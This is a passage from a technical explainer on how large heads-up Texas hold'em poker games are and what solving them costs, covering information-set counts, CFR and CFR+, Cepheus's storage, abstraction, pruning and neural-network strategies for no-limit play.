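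Some betting sequences lead to the next round. On the flop these are two checks, or a call after one to four bets, again with or without an opening check. That makes nine, and the same reasoning gives seven before the flop. Stacks in the limit event are large enough to cover every possible bet, so each round offers the same choices whatever happened earlier. The numbers therefore multiply:

| Round | Betting decisions | One-player deals | Information sets |
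|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 8 | 1,326 | 10,608 |
| Flop | 7 × 10 = 70 | 25,989,600 | 1,819,272,000 |
| Turn | 7 × 9 × 10 = 630 | 1,221,511,200 | 769,552,056,000 |
| River | 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 | 56,189,515,200 | 318,594,551,184,000 |
| Total | 6,378 | | 319,365,922,522,608 |

The total is about 3.194 × 10^14 information sets, more than 99% of them on the river. Merging equivalent suits leaves 1.380 × 10^13 information sets, with 3.589 × 10^13 infoset-actions. In early 2013, Johanson thought an exact solution was beyond conventional hardware but conceivable as hardware improved. Less than two years later, his university's Computer Poker Research Group had essentially solved the game with a program called *CFR+*, whose code is available.

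### Why the same calculation fails in no-limit

In no-limit, the bets in one round determine what the players can do in the next, so there is no single number of flop betting sequences to put into the multiplication. Suppose that Ann and Ben each put in 19,900 chips before the flop and have 100 left. The minimum bet is also 100, so the only possible bet on the flop is all-in. The first player can check or bet, the second can do the same after a check, and each may have to respond to a bet, which makes four decisions. In the hand they actually played, they reached the flop with 19,700 chips each and had a vast number of possible betting sequences.

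Listing the betting sequences one by one is also impossible, because in the current competition game about 2 × 10^95 of them lead to a decision before the flop, even without considering the cards.

### Counting without listing

Johanson's solution uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones that recur. This works because a player's legal actions depend on very little of the past. The program tracks how many chips the player has left, how large a bet the player faces, and whether a check or call would pass the turn to the opponent instead of ending the round, which Johanson labels "check allowed".

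The first two numbers also determine the opponent's stack, because both players started with the same amount. If a player has 19,950 chips left and faces a bet of 50, the opponent has 19,900. The same two numbers determine the minimum raise, since the bet a player faces is normally the size of the last raise. The dealer's first decision is an exception, because calling takes 50 chips but a raise must be at least 100.

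Together with the current round, these items make up a configuration. Two decisions with the same configuration have identical betting possibilities from then on, however the players reached them. The program therefore only needs to track how many betting sequences lead to each configuration, not the individual sequences.

The base case is the start of the hand, when the dealer has 19,950 chips left, needs 50 more to call, and can pass the turn to the opponent by calling. Exactly one sequence of actions, the empty one, leads to this configuration.

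In the inductive step, if n sequences lead to a configuration, the program adds n to the tally for every configuration that a legal action there can produce. At the dealer's first decision, for example, n is 1. A call adds 1 to the tally for the configuration in which the opponent has 19,900 chips left and faces no bet, and each of the 19,801 possible raises adds 1 to the tally for a different configuration. For each configuration, the program also adds n to the number of decisions in that round and n times the number of legal actions to the number of sequence-actions.

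The program must finish each tally before it uses it, so the order of the work matters:

1. It takes the four rounds in order.
2. Within a round, it starts with the configurations where a check or call would pass the turn.
3. Within each of these two groups, it goes from the largest remaining stack to the smallest.
4. For each stack, it goes from the smallest bet faced to the largest.

This order works because chips move in only one direction. If a player with s chips faces a bet of b and raises, the opponent has s − b chips left, so the new configuration comes later in the list. If a player who faces no bet makes one, the opponent has the same stack but now faces a larger bet, so this configuration also comes later. The program therefore needs to visit each configuration only once.

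The largest game has up to 20,000 possible stacks and 20,000 possible bets to face, so it requires about 400 million tallies. The program reuses the same table for every round, and a separate list records how many sequences enter the next round with each stack size. The tallies quickly exceed what a 64-bit integer can hold, so Johanson used a software library for integers of any length. The largest game took nearly two days to count, while the two earlier competition games took 47 and 32 seconds. Johanson's open-source code, *Count NL Infosets*, also counts limit games.

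### A game small enough to count by hand

A game with blinds of 1 and 2 and stacks of 4 chips illustrates the method. The dealer has 3 chips left and needs 1 to call. The smallest legal raise is to 4 chips, which is all-in, so the dealer can fold, call or go all-in.

If the dealer calls, the other player has 2 chips left and can check or go all-in. A player who faces an all-in bet has 2 chips left and can only fold or call for 2. This final configuration can arise in two ways, because the dealer can go all-in immediately or call and then face an all-in bet. The program stores it once, with a tally of 2.

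| Pre-flop configuration | Sequences leading to it | Legal actions | Sequence-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips left, faces 1 | 1 | fold, call, all-in | 3 |
| 2 chips left, faces 0 | 1 | check, all-in | 2 |
| 2 chips left, faces 2 | 2 | fold, call | 4 |
| Total | 4 | | 9 |

The players have decisions to make on the flop only if the dealer calls and the other player checks before it. Each then has 2 chips left. The first player can check or go all-in, and after a check the second player has the same choice. Either player may face an all-in bet, and can then call or fold. That makes four decisions with two actions each, or eight sequence-actions. If both players check, the same round repeats on the turn, and two more checks there repeat it on the river. Johanson's method does not count the forced moves after a called all-in bet.

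With four betting decisions in each round, the number of information sets is four times the sum of the one-player deals:

4 × (1,326 + 25,989,600 + 1,221,511,200 + 56,189,515,200) = 229,748,069,304

Counting only canonical deals gives 9,939,059,676 information sets. The number of canonical infoset-actions is 9 × 169 for the pre-flop plus 8 times the total number of canonical deals in the later rounds, or 19,878,119,521. Counting all deals, even a game in which all-in is the only possible bet has almost 230 billion information sets. Nearly all of them come from the cards, since the whole game has only 16 betting decisions.

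### The three competition games

Johanson applied the algorithm to the three no-limit games that the Annual Computer Poker Competition had used by then:

| Years | Blinds | Stack in chips | Stack in big blinds | Game states | Information sets | Canonical infoset-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 7.16 × 10^75 | 7.23 × 10^72 | 9.38 × 10^71 |
| 2009 | 1 and 2 | 400 | 200 | 1.38 × 10^51 | 1.39 × 10^48 | 1.80 × 10^47 |
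| From 2010 | 50 and 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 8.27 × 10^160 |

The caption of his detailed table for the 2009 game has a misprint: it gives the stack as $4,000 instead of $400. The section heading has the correct amount, which equals 200 big blinds of $2.

The earlier estimate of 10^71 states for the 2007 game was too low by a factor of about 70,000. Johanson calls it "quite close", which is fair for numbers this large. The exact number of states in the current game has 165 digits.

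Later writers do not always distinguish these measures. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the state space of no-limit hold'em between 10^18 and 10^161. The lower figure is the usual rounded size of the limit game. The upper figure matches the number of information sets in the current no-limit game, which has almost 1,000 times as many states as information sets.

### Where the size comes from

In the current game, about 1.13 × 10^151 betting sequences lead to a decision on the river. Each can occur with any of the 5.6 × 10^10 one-player deals, and multiplying the two gives the total of 6.38 × 10^161 decisions. The cards therefore contribute fewer than 11 of the nearly 162 powers of ten, and the betting contributes the rest. In the four-chip game, the cards contributed more than the betting.

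The total is large because raises can follow one another in so many different ways. Most decisions offer very few actions, although some allow thousands of bet sizes. Dividing the canonical infoset-actions of the current game by its 2.76 × 10^160 canonical information sets gives an average of only three actions per decision. Almost every decision allows a fold and a call, and each raise leads to one new decision for the opponent, so there are about as many raises as decisions. A decision with 10,000 possible raises produces 10,000 further decisions, many of which allow two raises or fewer.

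The number of these sequences depends heavily on the size of a chip. If both players reach the river with two big blinds left and the blinds are 1 and 2, each player has 4 chips and can bet 2, 3 or 4. A bet of 2 or 3 leads to two decisions, because the opponent can go all-in and the bettor must then respond. A bet of 4 leads to one. The three bets therefore lead to five decisions, and either player may be the bettor. Adding each player's decision about whether to bet gives 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 decisions.

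With blinds of 50 and 100, the players have 200 chips each and can bet any amount from 100 to 200. The opponent can go all-in over any of these 101 sizes except 200. This gives 2 × 100 + 1 = 201 decisions after a bet, and 2 + 2 × 201 = 404 in total. The stacks are the same size relative to the blinds, but the number of betting decisions has grown by a factor of 34. With 200 big blinds and four rounds, players can raise many more times, and the factor compounds.

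The 2009 and 2010 competition games both have stacks of 200 big blinds, but a big blind is 2 chips in the 2009 game and 100 in the 2010 game. This change alone raised the number of information sets from about 10^48 to 10^161. The current game is about 10^89 times larger than the one used in 2007, although the 2007 stacks were two and a half times as deep in big blinds.

### What the count says about difficulty

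The extra states under the 2010 rules come from distinctions that rarely matter, so it is hard to believe that these rules made poker 10^113 times more difficult. If two players agreed to bet only in multiples of 50 chips, they would be playing the 2009 game with every amount multiplied by 50. Johanson remarks that a program with a $20,000 stack would probably gain little by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet, and could treat both as $100.

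Opponents do not have to agree to such a restriction, so a program that considers only a few bet sizes must interpret all the others. Gilpin and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in the 2007 game. Their betting model allowed the dealer to add either 5 chips or 999 at the first decision. If an opponent added 500, which is slightly closer to 5 than to 999, a program that chose the nearest amount would treat an enormous bet as a small one and call with weak cards. They report that choosing the nearest amount led their program to play some hands badly in the competition. Comparing ratios fixes this case, because 500 is 100 times 5 but only about half of 999. A program can therefore deal with many extra bet sizes without a separate strategy for each one.

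Some games with infinitely many information sets have solutions that fit on a page. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) studies a version of von Neumann's poker model in which the players' hands are random numbers between 0 and 1. One player may bet any amount between two limits, and the other can only call or fold. The paper derives formulas for an equilibrium. Without limits on the bet size, the bettor wins an average of 1/14 of the pot, or about 7.1%.

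The same model shows that a huge increase in the number of possible bets can make little difference to the result. If the bettor may use only one size, the best choice is the pot. At equilibrium the bettor then bets with hands above 7/9, bluffs with those below 1/9 and checks the rest, while the opponent calls with hands above 5/9. This earns the bettor an average of 1/18 of the pot, or 5.6%. Allowing infinitely many sizes adds only about 1.6% of the pot. The model has one round and no raises, so this figure does not carry over to hold'em.

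Real hold'em with short stacks is a similar example. In *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) analysed a match in which two players have 8,000 chips between them, the blinds are 300 and 600, and play continues until one player has all the chips. They considered an exact solution completely infeasible, so they calculated the best strategy for a player who always folds or goes all-in before the flop. This restriction removes all later betting and leaves each player with only 169 kinds of starting hand to consider.

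If both players use this restricted strategy, the winning chances it guarantees them add up to more than 98.6%, however the chips are divided. Each player's guarantee limits what the other can achieve, so an optimal strategy without the restriction could improve a player's chance of winning by at most 1.4 percentage points. Going all-in on every hand without looking at the cards comes within 5.3 points of optimal.

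Miltersen and Sørensen add that a comparable result for limit hold'em, with the same blinds and stacks, seemed out of reach at the time. No-limit was easier to analyse, even though it allows far more bets, because the stacks were short. The two players together had fewer than 14 big blinds, and such simple play would do much worse with 200 big blinds each.

*Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) tests a short-stack game in which players can only fold or go all-in. Removing actions that can never be better than the alternative eliminates more than half of the decisions. Of the 169 starting hands, one player is left with a real choice for 84 and the other for 73.

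Much of the gap between the state counts for chess and poker comes from what is being counted. Johanson cites 10^47 states for chess and 10^20 for backgammon. The chess figure counts each position once, regardless of the order of moves that led to it, while the poker figures count whole histories. If betting sequences with the same configuration also counted as one, each round of the current game would have at most a few hundred million betting positions instead of up to 10^151 betting sequences. A poker strategy cannot merge them in this way, because earlier bets are evidence about the opponent's cards.

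Another measure, information complexity, describes how hard a team's strategies are to represent. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) applies it to hold'em with four players in two teams, whose members cannot see each other's cards. Because all bets are public, the information complexity is at most 2 × 1,326 = 2,652, however finely the chips are divided.

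Results against professionals also suggest that a larger game is not necessarily harder to play well. The current no-limit game has about 2 × 10^147 times as many states as the limit game, yet programs beat professionals at it within about two years of the limit game's solution, without solving the no-limit game exactly. The count does matter for exact solution, because the standard guarantee for how fast CFR approaches an equilibrium depends on the number of information sets, and a basic version of the algorithm must store values for every action at every information set.

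Restricting the bets makes the game much smaller. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a version with stacks of 100 big blinds, 14 bet sizes based on the pot, an all-in option and a separate set of opening raises before the flop. It also combines betting sequences that lead to the same situation, and finds 1.338 × 10^20 information sets. The river has about 2.4 billion betting decisions and 56 billion one-player deals, so the cards again contribute more than the bets. *NashPG* calls an exact count of the full game intractable, partly because it lets stacks change from one hand to the next. When stacks reset before every hand, as they do under the competition rules, Johanson's program computes the exact count in two days.

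## What a full strategy would cost to store

A finished strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each infoset-action. A byte has 256 possible values, enough to record a probability to within about 0.2 percentage points. Johanson calculates that a complete strategy for limit hold'em would fill 33 terabytes at one byte per probability. Computing the strategy takes far more space, because counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the usual method, stores two numbers for every infoset-action, both at higher precision than one byte allows.

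### Two numbers for every action

CFR plays both sides of the game against itself many times. On each pass, or iteration, it works out what every legal action would have been worth against the opponent's current strategy, and subtracts what the player's own current mixture of actions earned. The difference is the action's regret for that iteration, and it is positive if the player would have done better by always taking that action. CFR adds up these differences over all iterations. The running total R(I, a) for action a at information set I then sets the next strategy, by a rule called regret matching:

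σ(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / (the sum of R⁺(I, b) over all legal actions b)

Here R⁺ equals R if R is positive and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

Suppose Ben faces a raise and has accumulated regrets of 3 for calling, 1 for folding and −2 for raising again. The positive regrets add up to 4, so he calls with probability 3/4, folds with probability 1/4 and never raises. On the next iteration, calling is worth −4, folding 0 and raising −2, so Ben's expected payoff is 3/4 × (−4) + 1/4 × 0 = −3. Calling did 1 worse than that, folding 3 better and raising 1 better, so the accumulated regrets become 2, 4 and −1. He now calls one third of the time, folds two thirds of the time and never raises.

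CFR weights each of these values by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to the information set. It leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there, which is why the values are called "counterfactual". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this omission keeps the updates from falling to zero at information sets the player rarely reaches.

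CFR keeps a running sum of past strategies alongside the regrets, because the strategy on any single iteration can be poor. Ann's bluffing and Ben's calling keep rising and falling in response to each other, but the average of all the strategies so far settles down. If neither player's regret per iteration exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. Regret per iteration falls at least as fast as 1/√T after T iterations, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations.

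Although CFR stores two numbers per action, it needed much less memory than linear programming when it appeared in 2007. According to Bowling and colleagues, CFR's memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, while efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of that number. The largest poker game that researchers had solved by linear programming, in 2005, had 3.94 million information sets. By 2012, researchers had used CFR on a simplified version of limit hold'em with 38 billion.

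### From counts to bytes

The storage formula is a multiplication:

bytes = infoset-actions × numbers kept for each × bytes per number

A standard version of CFR stores two 8-byte numbers for each infoset-action, or 16 bytes. The table applies the formula to canonical infoset-actions, and the CFR totals for the last three games come from Johanson. A terabyte here is 2^40 bytes and a yottabyte is 2^80 bytes, or about 1.1 trillion terabytes, but the gigabytes in the first row are billions of bytes.

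| Game | Infoset-actions | Finished strategy, 1 byte each | Solving with CFR, 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit, blinds 1 and 2, stacks of 4 | 1.99 × 10^10 | 20 GB | 318 GB |
| Limit hold'em | 3.589 × 10^13 | 33 TB | 523 TB |
| No-limit, 2009 competition | 1.80 × 10^47 | 1.49 × 10^23 YB | 2.383 × 10^24 YB |
| HUNL, current rules | 8.27 × 10^160 | 6.84 × 10^136 YB | 1.094 × 10^138 YB |

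Even for the game in the first row, CFR needs more memory than an ordinary desktop computer has. At the other end of the table, HUNL needs about 10^58 times as much memory as the observable universe would provide if each of its roughly 10^80 atoms could hold a yottabyte.

### How Cepheus solved limit hold'em

Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, describes the engineering behind it.

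Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets any negative regret total to zero. In Ben's example, CFR+ would have reset the total for raising from −2 to 0 before the next iteration. The gain of 1 would then have brought it to 1 instead of −1, and Ben would have started raising immediately, with probability 1/7. Under plain CFR, an action that has done badly for a long time needs enough gains to offset its accumulated losses first. CFR+ also updates the two players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

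On ten randomly generated games with 1,000 strategies for each player, CFR needed 510 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, and CFR+ needed 83. Tammelin and colleagues could not prove that CFR+ is faster in general, but they did prove that it has the same kind of worst-case guarantee as CFR. That guarantee is far too weak to certify a solution. Cepheus ran 1,579 iterations on limit hold'em, and the bound after that many is that the average strategies are within about 6 × 10^13 big blinds a hand of equilibrium, though a player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand. The researchers therefore had to compute a best response to find out how good the strategy was.

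Halving the precision to 4 bytes per number brought the storage down from 523 to 262 terabytes. The team then compressed the data in two steps:

1. They multiplied each value by a scaling factor and cut off everything after the decimal point, because whole numbers compress better than floating-point numbers.
2. They sorted the public cards by how many suits could still make a flush, and the private hands by strength. Neighbouring hands then tend to have similar values, so a program can predict each value from earlier ones and store only the error.

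In tests on Rhode Island hold'em, a small research game, four of the eleven scaling factors rounded so coarsely that CFR+ failed to reach the target within 2,000 iterations. Very coarse rounding could also increase memory use, because the extra iterations led to larger regret totals.

The final size was 10.9 terabytes, a 24th of the uncompressed data. Bowling and colleagues note that this figure leaves out the average strategy. They had found that the current strategy under CFR+ was itself approaching equilibrium, and they measured it as less exploitable than the average, so they discarded the average. This halved the data, and compression reduced the rest by a factor of about 12.

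Even then the regrets did not fit in the cluster's 6.4 terabytes of working memory, spread across 200 machines. The team divided the game at the end of the flop betting. There are 63 betting sequences that reach the turn and 1,755 flops that differ by more than the names of the suits, which makes 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the start of the game and sent each subgame the probabilities of reaching it with each private hand. The other 199 machines loaded their subgames from disk, decompressed a portion at a time, updated it, saved it and sent back the value of each hand. Each iteration used about 2 gigabytes of network traffic, which was negligible, and reading from disk added only about 5% to the running time.

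Each iteration took 61 minutes, and the computation used 4,800 processors for 68 days. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand, just under the target of 1. Bowling and colleagues based the target on their imagined 70-year player, who would play about 61 million hands at 200 an hour. Results of single hands have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so an edge of up to 1.64 × 5/√61,000,000, or about 1 mbb/hand, could be indistinguishable from luck. The solution also puts the value of the dealer's position in limit hold'em between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand.

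### Why the same route is closed for no-limit

Compression as effective as that used for Cepheus would reduce the storage for HUNL from about 10^138 yottabytes to somewhere above 10^136. Splitting the game at the end of the flop betting would not help either, because it would produce about 1.8 × 10^124 subgames, too many to store even as a list. Even with unlimited disk space, a single iteration on the Cepheus cluster would take more than 10^143 years.

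Faster hardware cannot close gaps of this size. Programs that play HUNL therefore store a strategy for a much smaller game, compute parts of the strategy as needed, or replace the table of probabilities with a formula that takes less space. Most combine several of these methods.

### Grouping hands

The oldest method is abstraction. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes building a smaller game that resembles the original, solving it, and translating its solution back. To reduce the number of distinct hands, a program sorts similar ones into buckets and stores one set of probabilities for each bucket. With 1,000 buckets on the river, each betting decision there needs 1,000 sets of probabilities instead of 2.4 billion.

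The program must then play all hands in the same group the same way. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) reports an experiment showing how much this can weaken a strategy. In Leduc hold'em, each player has one private card and there is one public card, all drawn from two jacks, two queens and two kings. The experiment's abstraction hid the difference between a public queen and a public king from a player holding a jack, and between a public jack and a public queen from a player holding a king. Players still knew exactly how likely they were to beat a random hand, but the resulting strategy was exploitable for 0.382 chips a hand, with each player putting in one chip to start.

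Chance of winning is therefore a poor guide on its own. Later methods group hands by how they are likely to develop, so a flush draw and a weak pair can go into different groups even if they win equally often. Many also let the program forget earlier rounds, which frees memory for finer distinctions in the current one. *KrwEmd* (2025) argues that forgetting everything goes too far, because it groups hands that differ significantly. When Ann reached the river, her ace and five of spades were worth the same as the ace and five of hearts. But only the spades had been drawing to a flush, so a player would have had different reasons to bet the two hands on the flop. A program that forgets earlier rounds cannot tell them apart on the river.

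Finer groups do not guarantee a better strategy. The solver computes a strategy against an opponent who is also confined to the abstract game. A real opponent is not, so a strategy from a finer abstraction can be more exploitable than one from a coarser one. Sandholm acknowledges that this cast doubt on the whole approach, but reports that finer groups have led to stronger play in practice in large games such as hold'em.

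Lossy grouping is becoming optional for two-card hands. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) solves parts of HUNL during play and by default merges only strategically identical hands. Using 50 groups instead would cut the total time for one iteration on each of the four rounds from about 157 milliseconds to 53. Li and Huang consider lossy grouping necessary for games such as pot-limit Omaha, where each player has four private cards and 270,725 possible hands.

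### Allowing few bet sizes

Grouping hands alone cannot make HUNL small enough, because almost all of its size comes from the betting. Li and Huang call restricting the bets a necessary abstraction. They allow two or three raise sizes at each decision, whereas Ben could choose from more than 12,000 in his last decision against Ann.

The program gives up knowing how to answer every other bet, and must translate it into one of the listed sizes. For this, Sandholm gives a formula that he developed with Sam Ganzfried and that most leading competition teams adopted. Suppose the opponent bets x, which lies between two listed sizes A and B, all measured in pots. The program treats the bet as A with probability

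(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. If the listed sizes are one pot and an all-in bet of 19 pots, a bet of 10 pots is exactly halfway between them. A rule based on distance would treat it as a pot-sized bet half the time. The formula gives (9 × 2)/(18 × 11) = 1/11, so the program treats the bet as all-in 91% of the time, which is sensible for such a large bet. The even split comes at about 2.6 pots.

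Sandholm nevertheless called translation a significant weakness that left even the best programs of the time "highly exploitable by clever bet sizing". Later programs avoided much of the problem by solving a new subgame that included the opponent's actual bet.

### Pruning

An action with a very negative regret total has probability zero and will keep it for many iterations, so CFR can save time by pruning the action, which means skipping everything that follows it until its regret could become positive again. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) presents a method that also saves space by deleting the regrets stored beyond a pruned action. If the action comes back into consideration, the method computes a best response there to the opponent's average strategy and fills in the regrets as if the player had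 used that response from the start.

Regrets make up half of the stored data, and the average strategy makes up the other half. The method can also delete the average strategy beyond an action that the player has hardly ever reached, though this slightly raises exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, total storage fell by about half. In a larger version with five bet sizes, it fell by a factor of 7 with CFR and 10 with CFR+. The saving grows with the number of bad actions. Brown and Sandholm proved that in the long run CFR needs to store regrets only for actions that are part of a best response to some equilibrium.

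CFR has to discover which actions are bad before it can prune them, so it needs enough memory for the entire game at the start. Brown and Sandholm suggest skipping the early iterations by starting from the solution of a smaller abstract game. For HUNL, pruning is useful mainly inside a game that other methods have already reduced. Li and Huang prune before the first iteration. Several neural networks estimate a range for the value of each action, and the program removes an action if the top of its range is below the bottom of another action's range. In their earlier work, this made solving up to 100 times faster.

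### Keeping the top and recomputing the rest

CFR-D, the algorithm of Burch and colleagues, never stores the whole game at once. It divides the game into a trunk of early decisions and the subgames that follow. On each iteration, it solves the subgames one at a time under the current trunk strategy, uses the value of each hand at the top of the subgame to update the trunk, and discards the rest. When the iterations end, it keeps only the trunk strategy and the average values at the top of each subgame. When play reaches a subgame, the program computes a strategy for it again. *Student of Games* (2021) explains that this requires the player's own range and the value of each hand the opponent could hold.

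Burch and colleagues calculated that limit hold'em would fit in less than 16 gigabytes with this method, instead of more than 200 terabytes, but the method takes more computing time. Plain CFR needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε² to bring the error below ε. CFR-D needs that many in the trunk, and each of them requires a similar number in every subgame, so the work grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much work instead of four times. Burch and colleagues judged this too slow for limit hold'em at the time, and the team behind Cepheus chose compression instead.

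Ideally, dividing a game halfway reduces the storage it needs to about the square root of the original amount. HUNL has 6.4 × 10^161 information sets, so a program would still have to store about 8 × 10^80. Programs therefore combine recomputation with a short list of bet sizes, and many also stop the calculation before the end of the hand and estimate the value of what follows. In 2018, *Depth-limited solving for imperfect-information games* described a program built this way that ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier top programs. A year earlier, Libratus had used a supercomputer during play.

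Li and Huang's system needs little storage because, for each decision, it builds a tree that ends with the current betting round. With three raise sizes and deep stacks, the tree has 853 betting positions. After a flop, each player could hold any of 1,176 two-card hands from the 49 remaining cards, so the two players together have 853 × 2 × 1,176 = 2,006,256 information sets. Storing the regrets and average strategy would take less than 200 megabytes, at 16 bytes per action and up to six actions per information set.

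On each iteration, the system calculates how likely each hand is to reach each position. A neural network then estimates the value of every hand at the end of the round, and the system passes these values back up the tree to update the regrets. On the river, it compares the hands directly instead of using the network. An iteration after the flop takes about 50 milliseconds on a desktop computer with one graphics processor, which allows around 100 iterations in five seconds.

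The program must repeat this work at every decision, and its answers depend on the accuracy of the network. It also never produces a complete strategy that researchers could check against a best response. Li and Huang measure exploitability only in one river subgame, with pruning and the network turned off. In that test, their solver's strategy was about one seventh as exploitable as the one PokerRL, an open-source solver, found in the same time.

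### Replacing the table with a neural network

A neural network can also replace the whole table. It takes the cards and the betting as input and computes the probabilities of the possible actions, so its size does not depend on the number of information sets. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained such a network for full HUNL without grouping hands, fixing a list of bet sizes or solving subgames.

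Their network outputs probabilities for folding, calling and each of several bell curves over bet size, measured as a fraction of the pot. To bet, the program picks a curve and draws a size from it. The curves' centres start between one third of the pot and three times the pot, and training adjusts their centres and widths, so the program learns its own bet sizes. Training also penalises the network for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself. This damps the cycling that makes CFR store an average strategy, so the latest network can serve as the final strategy.

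After four days of self-play on one graphics processor, the network played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. The network won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand, a margin too uncertain to show which program is stronger. Slumbot's developer had worked on it for five years, so this is a strong result for so little computation and poker knowledge.

The network lacks a table's guarantees. It uses the same parameters for every situation, so improving its play in one place can make it worse in another, and the convergence proofs cover only strategies with a single bell curve. Kubíček and colleagues also tested it with local best response, a program that searches for weaknesses and gives a lower bound on exploitability. They report −1,622.7 ± 158.9 without stating the unit or whose winnings it represents. They plot it among the network's own head-to-head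 results, which suggests that the network lost about 1.6 big blinds a hand, more than twice what it would lose by folding every time. If so, the network is far from equilibrium even though it is competitive with Slumbot.

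## Flop hold'em and turn hold'em: rules and storage

In full HUNL, researchers can usually find only a lower bound on exploitability, as Kubíček and colleagues did with local best response. Brown and Sandholm wanted exact figures for their subgame-solving methods, so they tested them on two shortened games. No-limit flop hold'em (NLFH) ends after the betting on the flop, and no-limit turn hold'em (NLTH) ends after the betting on the turn. Both games also allow only a few bet sizes, which shrinks them far more than removing rounds does.

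### The rules

Both games keep HUNL's deck, private cards, blinds, stacks and order of play. They differ from HUNL in length and in the choice of bets:

| | HUNL | NLTH | NLFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting rounds | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Public cards | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cards each player can use at showdown | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Bet sizes | any whole number of chips within the limits | two | a few, depending on the version |

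No-limit flop hold'em (NLFH) comes in several versions. Brown and Sandholm used a small one and a large one to study what happens when a program groups similar hands. They used a third to study responses to unexpected bets. In that version, players may bet half the pot, three quarters of the pot or the whole pot, with one bet before the flop and up to three on the flop.

The third version also has no stack limit, according to an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Sandholm, *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. A program that treats an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one can badly misjudge how many chips remain, and they did not want that problem to make their own methods look better by comparison. A limit of 20,000 chips would have made no difference anyway. If one player raises to 300 before the flop and the other calls, the pot is 600. Each pot-sized bet or raise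 triples the pot once it is called, so three of them bring it to 16,200, of which each player has contributed 8,100.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses a similarly named game, Flop Hold'em Poker, in which all raises have a fixed size, as in limit hold'em. Exploitability figures from that game are not comparable with those from no-limit flop hold'em (NLFH).

### Showdowns with fewer cards

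In NLFH each player ends with five cards, two private and three public, and uses all of them. In NLTH each player uses the best five of six. Hands are ranked as in HUNL.

Suppose Ann and Ben had played their earlier hand as NLFH, in a version that allowed the same bets. The flop of K♠ 8♠ 3♥ would have been the last public cards, and Ben's call of Ann's 400-chip bet would have led directly to a showdown. Ben's pair of kings would have beaten Ann's ace high, and her four spades would not have counted. In NLTH they would also have seen the jack of clubs and had another round of betting. Ben would still have won, with a pair of kings and the jack, ten and eight.

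Good hands are rarer with fewer cards. About half of all five-card hands are worse than a pair, compared with 17% when a player can choose the best five of seven cards. Flushes make up 0.2% of five-card hands, compared with about 3% with seven cards. A player in NLFH can therefore win a showdown with cards that would usually lose in the full game.

### What "unabstracted" means

Brown and Sandholm report that an unabstracted strategy stored in double-precision numbers, which use 8 bytes each, takes 1.1 GB for small NLFH, 4 GB for large NLFH and 35 GB for NLTH.

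"Unabstracted" refers to the cards, meaning that the strategy has separate probabilities for every canonical hand. Brown and Sandholm tested abstractions in NLFH that sort the 1,286,792 canonical flop hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. Even with 30,000 groups, a strategy for small NLFH would shrink from 1.1 GB to about 26 MB.

The rules of these games remove nearly all the bets that a player could make in HUNL, so an unabstracted strategy needs no entries for them. The short list of bets that remains would be an abstraction in a program for HUNL, because an opponent could choose a size that is not on it, which the rules of NLFH don't allow.

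Solving the games with standard CFR would take twice as much space at the same precision, or about 2.2, 8 and 70 GB. An ordinary desktop computer could hold the data for either NLFH game, and a workstation could hold the 70 GB.

### Working backwards from the gigabytes

The storage figures make it possible to estimate how much betting each game contains. Almost all of the space goes to the last round, because it has by far the most hands. If the strategy stores one 8-byte number for each infoset-action, then

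betting actions per hand ≈ bytes / (8 × canonical hands in the last round)

Here a betting action is one legal choice after one particular sequence of bets. For small NLFH, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^9 / (8 × 1,286,792), or about 107. The table compares the estimates with limit hold'em, for which Johanson gives exact counts. The storage figures for limit hold'em come from solving the same formula for storage.

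| Game and round | Canonical hands | Betting actions per hand | Storage at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small NLFH, flop | 1,286,792 | about 107 | 1.1 GB |
| Large NLFH, flop | 1,286,792 | about 389 | 4 GB |
| Limit hold'em, flop | 1,286,792 | 182 | 1.9 GB |
| NLTH, turn | 55,190,538 | about 79 | 35 GB |
| Limit hold'em, turn | 55,190,538 | 1,638 | 723 GB |

The estimates are rough because they treat a gigabyte as a billion bytes. If Brown and Sandholm meant 2^30 bytes, the three numbers rise to about 115, 417 and 85. Rounding matters too, especially for the 4 GB figure. Ignoring the earlier rounds makes little difference, since there are only 169 canonical hands before the flop, and the turn has 43 times as many as the flop.

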